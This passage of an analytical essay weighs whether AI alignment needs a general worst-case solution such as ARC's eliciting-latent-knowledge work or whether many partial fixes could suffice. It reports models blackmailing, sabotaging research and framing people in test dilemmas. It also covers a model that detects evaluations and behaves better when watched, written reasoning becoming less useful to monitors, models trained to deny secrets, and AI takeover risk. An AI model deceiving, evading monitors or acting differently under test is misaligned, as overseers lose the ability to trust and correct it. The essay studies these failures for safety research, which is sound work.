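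Christiano thinks this difference matters less than it seems. He doubts that full precision makes theory problems solvable, and he feels that a precise problem lies behind the vague one. So few people use his approach that the effort spent on finding alignment's definitions may be no more than a new field normally needs.

That is a fair reason not to give up after five years, but it weakens his original comparison. If alignment is still at that stage, the record of well-defined problems is mainly evidence about what will happen afterwards.

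Mathematicians also have reasons to believe a claim before anyone proves it. Christiano told Patel that most claims mathematicians believe already have fairly compelling informal arguments, which hold unless some unexpected structure interferes. Years without a proof therefore do little to lower their confidence. The hope for a worst-case alignment solution doesn't have an argument like that. Christiano's 50% came from intuitions about feasibility, so there is less reason to stay confident when progress is disappointing.

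The comparison suits ARC's newer conjectures much better than the original problem. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a definite statement about circuits, and the matching sampling principle would be one too if someone could define "mechanistic". A few years without results on questions like these would be easier to interpret, and may also become less common.

### When AI joins the search

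This is changing quickly, as work on ARC's stronger conjecture about sampling shows. Besides the OpenAI model's counterexample, Hilton and colleagues reported some positive results. One of their mechanistic estimators, for the output covariance of several linear operators applied in sequence, achieves the improvement even in the worst case. Once ARC had stated its question exactly, it was possible to find both negative and positive results.

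AI can also do groundwork for theoretical research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution, a safety startup, used AI agents to write a computer-checked version of a large piece of mathematics, the resolution of singularities. A researcher and some agents prepared a 112-page plan, and other agents carried it out in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines of code at an estimated cost of $135,000. The company wants to use the result to study how the geometry of a network's loss relates to how well the network generalises.

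With help like this, a silent year could include far more searching than ARC's whole staff did before. If h rose to 40% and g to 10%, two silent years would lower the chance that a solution exists from 50% to 31%. Five silent years at the earlier guesses of 5% and 2% lowered it only to 46%. If h and g both rose to 40%, two silent years would leave the chance at 50%. But two silent years would then be only 36% likely, so seeing them would be a reason to doubt that AI was helping as much as people thought.

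So far the evidence of large gains comes mostly from tasks where success is easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the benchmark scores to improve the method. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

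Eliciting latent knowledge has no such score. An AI can propose many schemes, but people still have to judge whether each failure story is plausible, and they may miss mistakes. AI could therefore produce more false solutions as well as more real ones. As Patel summarises it, Christiano hopes that AIs will work out how to align superintelligence while AI progress is accelerating, since he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds. People would then be relying most on AI research when accepting a wrong answer would be most dangerous.

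How much a future lack of progress tells us will therefore depend on what ARC can define. If ARC states a version of the matching sampling principle that a computer can check, and capable AI systems then spend two years on it without finding a proof, a counterexample or a useful estimator, that will be better evidence about whether a solution exists than anything since 2021. If AI systems keep settling ARC's exact conjectures while nobody can define what counts as a mechanistic estimate, the obvious conclusion will be that the definition is the hard part, and the chance that a worst-case solution exists will stay roughly the same.

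## Is a general solution needed, or could many partial fixes be enough?

Whether a compact solution exists is a question about algorithms. Whether safety requires one depends on the AI systems people actually build, how those systems fail and how quickly developers can respond. People often argue about both at once, but either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second:

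| Does a compact solution exist? | Does safety require one? | What worst-case research is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A great deal, because finding the solution in time could prevent a catastrophe |
| Yes | No | Something, because one general method might be cheaper or more reliable than many fixes |
| No | Yes | Little as a search for a solution, but a convincing impossibility argument would be a strong reason not to build the most capable systems |
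| No | No | Mainly its counterexamples, which developers can turn into tests |

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a compact solution exists and a 25% chance that safety requires one. If the two are independent, the chance that a solution is both needed and possible (the first row) is 12.5%. But whatever makes AI hard to fix piece by piece might also make a general method impossible. If a solution exists in only 20% of the cases where partial fixes fail, the chance of the first row falls to 5%, and the chance that a solution is needed but doesn't exist (the third row) rises from 12.5% to 20%. The overall odds are still 50% and 25%. The value of the search therefore depends on how likely a solution is *if partial fixes fail*, whereas Christiano's 50% from 2021 was an estimate across all cases.

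Experience with partial fixes is mostly evidence about whether a general solution is needed, rather than whether one exists. Even if the fixes work for years, a compact solution that people didn't need could still exist. If they fail, people will need a general solution much more, but one will be no more likely to exist.

### The case for partial fixes

Christiano and colleagues saw two ways ELK could turn out well in practice without a worst-case solution. Extra sensors might turn out to be enough, which they called at best an "empirical contingency". Or a reporter trained on easy questions might stay honest on hard ones, because translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer. They found this second possibility plausible at first sight, and expected even some of the simplest approaches to play a role in practical alignment work.

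Both of these only have to be true in our world, not in every plausible one. Developers can also find out whether they are true as they go, which is the core of Jan Leike's case for improving safeguards along with the models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a recent example from Anthropic that Leike worked on, describes a routine for fixing failures. Researchers guess the root cause of a failure, test the guess with experiments, and look for a fix that also improves results on a test unlike the training data. They then apply the fix to a large training run and watch for surprises. Each round starts from something a model actually did, so nobody has to judge whether a failure story is plausible.

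Their tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then tried several kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (about 30 million tokens, or pieces of text) | 15% |
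| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons (about 29 million tokens) | About 3% |
| More of the same (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because the advice data differs from the tests. In the advice data, a person has to decide what to do and the AI only discusses it with them, whereas in the tests the AI acts on its own. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of bad behaviour, while training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour there.

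The details mattered a lot. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that on paper, and finding such effects is an advantage of working by experiment.

The results suggest that fewer fixes may be needed than it seems, because one fix can prevent failures it wasn't designed for. But they don't show that this is typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic, writing that in Anthropic's experience alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov's team, whose most obvious fix was also narrow. The team doesn't fully understand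 why some of its methods work better than others, which makes it hard to predict where those methods will stop working.

AI can now help to find such fixes. The best training methods found by Chen and colleagues' AI agents also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic acknowledges that the team didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the improvements did persist after reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at making the model harmless. Later training aimed mainly at finishing difficult tasks may give a different result.

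### When the fixes fail together

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned to him, but that he was still very worried about future ones.

Christiano's position in 2026 is similar. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding and a little into fundamentally new methods. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which implies that they probably won't. Even if they hold up, he thinks developers could fail by using them badly.

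He worries that the methods could all fail for the same reason. Much current research tries to influence what models learn from training. It could fail if very capable models end up doing whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. Other research tries to stop an AI from doing harm by monitoring it or removing its incentive. That could fail once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out. A third group works on detecting misalignment, which wouldn't fix the problem by itself.

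Combining partial fixes helps much less if a single problem can defeat them all. Suppose a developer uses three methods, each with a 25% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.25³, or about 1.6%, and adding more methods soon makes it negligible. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a problem that defeats every method at once, and that each method otherwise fails independently 6.25% of the time. Each method still has a 25% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is now about 20%, and adding more methods with the same weakness cannot bring it below 20%.

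Several partial fixes could fail together if a model recognises when it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at noticing them and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers partly suppressed its internal signal for being tested, misalignment rose to roughly 8%. Such a model could make a useless fix look successful, and the same tests would not expose the mistake. However, the researchers caught the problem with a partial method, without having to explain the whole model.

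Monitoring has a similar weakness. Developers often watch for trouble by reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If this continues, every monitor that relies on written reasoning will get worse at the same time. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

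Developers also have to survive a failure to learn from it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can study safe inputs as much as they like, but a fix has to work on the dangerous ones the first time. Christiano has argued that researchers can reduce this problem by preferring methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. They can test many such methods on weaker models first. This is good advice for choosing fixes, though it doesn't rule out a common cause of failure that nobody has thought of.

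### What a backup is worth

Christiano expects that if developers waited for existing methods to break down before looking for a general one, they would be starting at a bad time. People would be busy with immediate threats, and AI systems might still produce research that looks good but isn't sound. He also doubts that watching the methods fail would teach researchers much. He thinks a model that tries to hack into a website to get a reward would need only more capability, not a surprising new way of thinking, to try to take over a government.

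Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance of succeeding in time. If existing methods had a 25% chance of breaking down, and the two outcomes were independent, a general method would be both needed and available in 2.5% of cases. Some of those cases might have turned out well even without ARC. Christiano's own estimate of the benefit is smaller. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

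If he is right, that is a lot for one small organisation to achieve. The estimate supports funding a few ambitious projects of this kind alongside the incremental work, but gives most researchers no reason to abandon that work. Someone who thinks a general method is least likely to exist in the worlds where partial fixes fail would give a much lower estimate.

### Getting models to reveal secrets

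Researchers have also made some progress on getting models to reveal what they know, without a general solution to ELK. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it:

- One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever using it.
- Another followed a hidden instruction written in a simple code, for example to reply in Polish.
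- The third gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

A smaller AI then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Two of the simplest worked best. The researchers began the model's answer with words like "My secret is:", or had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret might not apply. When they questioned the models directly, both techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and for gender, where a random guess would be right half the time. Both mostly failed for the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

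Techniques that inspect the model's internals were less successful. A model can refuse to answer without representing its secret internally, which may leave little to find. These techniques had looked much better on the secret word in an earlier draft of the paper, because the training data was so narrow that traces of the secret showed up in the model's activity even when it was irrelevant. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data removed this advantage. A partial method can therefore look good because of how researchers made the fault they test it on.

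The experiment covers the easier part of ELK. Every secret was something people already have a word for, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had put it there. In the SmartVault, people may have no word for what the model knows, and they may not know the right answer. Translating an unfamiliar way of thinking is quite different from getting a model to stop hiding a word. The failures also don't show that ELK needs a general solution, since simply switching languages made the secret word easier to extract.

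### Understanding part of a model

Developers might not need a separate fix for each failure if they understood everything a model does. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on that goal, breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey says the team has shifted over the past year towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar shift in 2025 after being disappointed by progress on its more ambitious work.

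Both teams are choosing what to do next, and neither has shown that full understanding is impossible. Developers urgently need tools that work on today's models, which would be a reason to change priorities even if the ambitious approach were sound. Some researchers have become more optimistic about that approach. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its best-known evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data.

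Christiano thinks the most ambitious interpretability work resembles ARC's and deserves the same kind of assessment, so the difficulties at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are some evidence that ARC's task is hard too. They matter less for ARC, though, because its explanations don't have to be readable by people. Labeling nearly every neuron wouldn't be enough for ARC, which also needs to predict how often the whole network will fail.

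### Is there a hard part that both approaches miss?

In July 2022, Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, reviewed a range of alignment plans and concluded that almost none of them addressed the central difficulty. He expected AI to go through a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment doesn't. He compared this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people invented birth control once they became intelligent enough. If AI changes in this way, fixes that worked before the turn may stop working after it.

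Soares thought ELK would run into the same trouble. He made his case in a dialogue with an imaginary version of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the plans he criticised. He had two objections:

1. The AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks, and very little of that is in their genes. A scheme that corrects the AI by adjusting its weights might not be able to keep up.
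2. The AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. Someone who had scanned animals' brains throughout evolution might understand their vision very well, and then be lost when one species invented language and abstract mathematics. If the reporter did keep up, it would have gone through the same change, and somebody would have to keep *it* honest.

He was just as doubtful about training an AI to be truthful. Nobody knew how to make an AI reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, through a sharp left turn, and truth is harder to specify than diamond. He supported work on many other problems, including better interpretability tools, but didn't expect that work to be enough without some deeper understanding of how to direct a highly capable mind.

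Christiano replied that ARC already considers abilities that extend well beyond training. It describes specific cases, such as an AI that reasons through longer chains of logic or keeps learning by trial and error after its release, and asks whether an alignment scheme would still work. On the second objection, he said that ARC wants to update the reporter after every small step of training, so that it never has to catch up with a fully trained AI that thinks in an alien way. He asked Soares what the AI would be computing if this approach failed.

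Part of Soares's second objection can be made that concrete. Some contest entries enlarged the predictor gradually. In ARC's counterexample to them, the predictor switches to a completely different way of predicting, which is quite similar to the problem Soares raised. So the builder–breaker game can represent at least one version of the problem that he thought it missed, though that doesn't make the problem any easier to solve.

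Another critic answered that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem might be the hardest part. If so, the critic argued, researchers who work only on failures they can describe would never reach that part, and would overlook dangers nobody has thought of. Christiano said he counted a difficulty as "concrete" if someone could give examples of it and show how it defeats particular schemes, even without stating it formally. He compared his critics to someone who tells a cryptographer not to bother with a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

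Christiano's position is better advice about what to do next, because researchers can learn from a specific failure, whereas a general warning gives them little to work on. But the failures they can describe may not be the ones that matter most. Christiano also pointed out that existing schemes all fail for more basic reasons, so nobody has an example of one that survives every concrete objection and then fails because of a sharp left turn. There is still no such example in 2026, but only because no scheme has yet survived the concrete objections.
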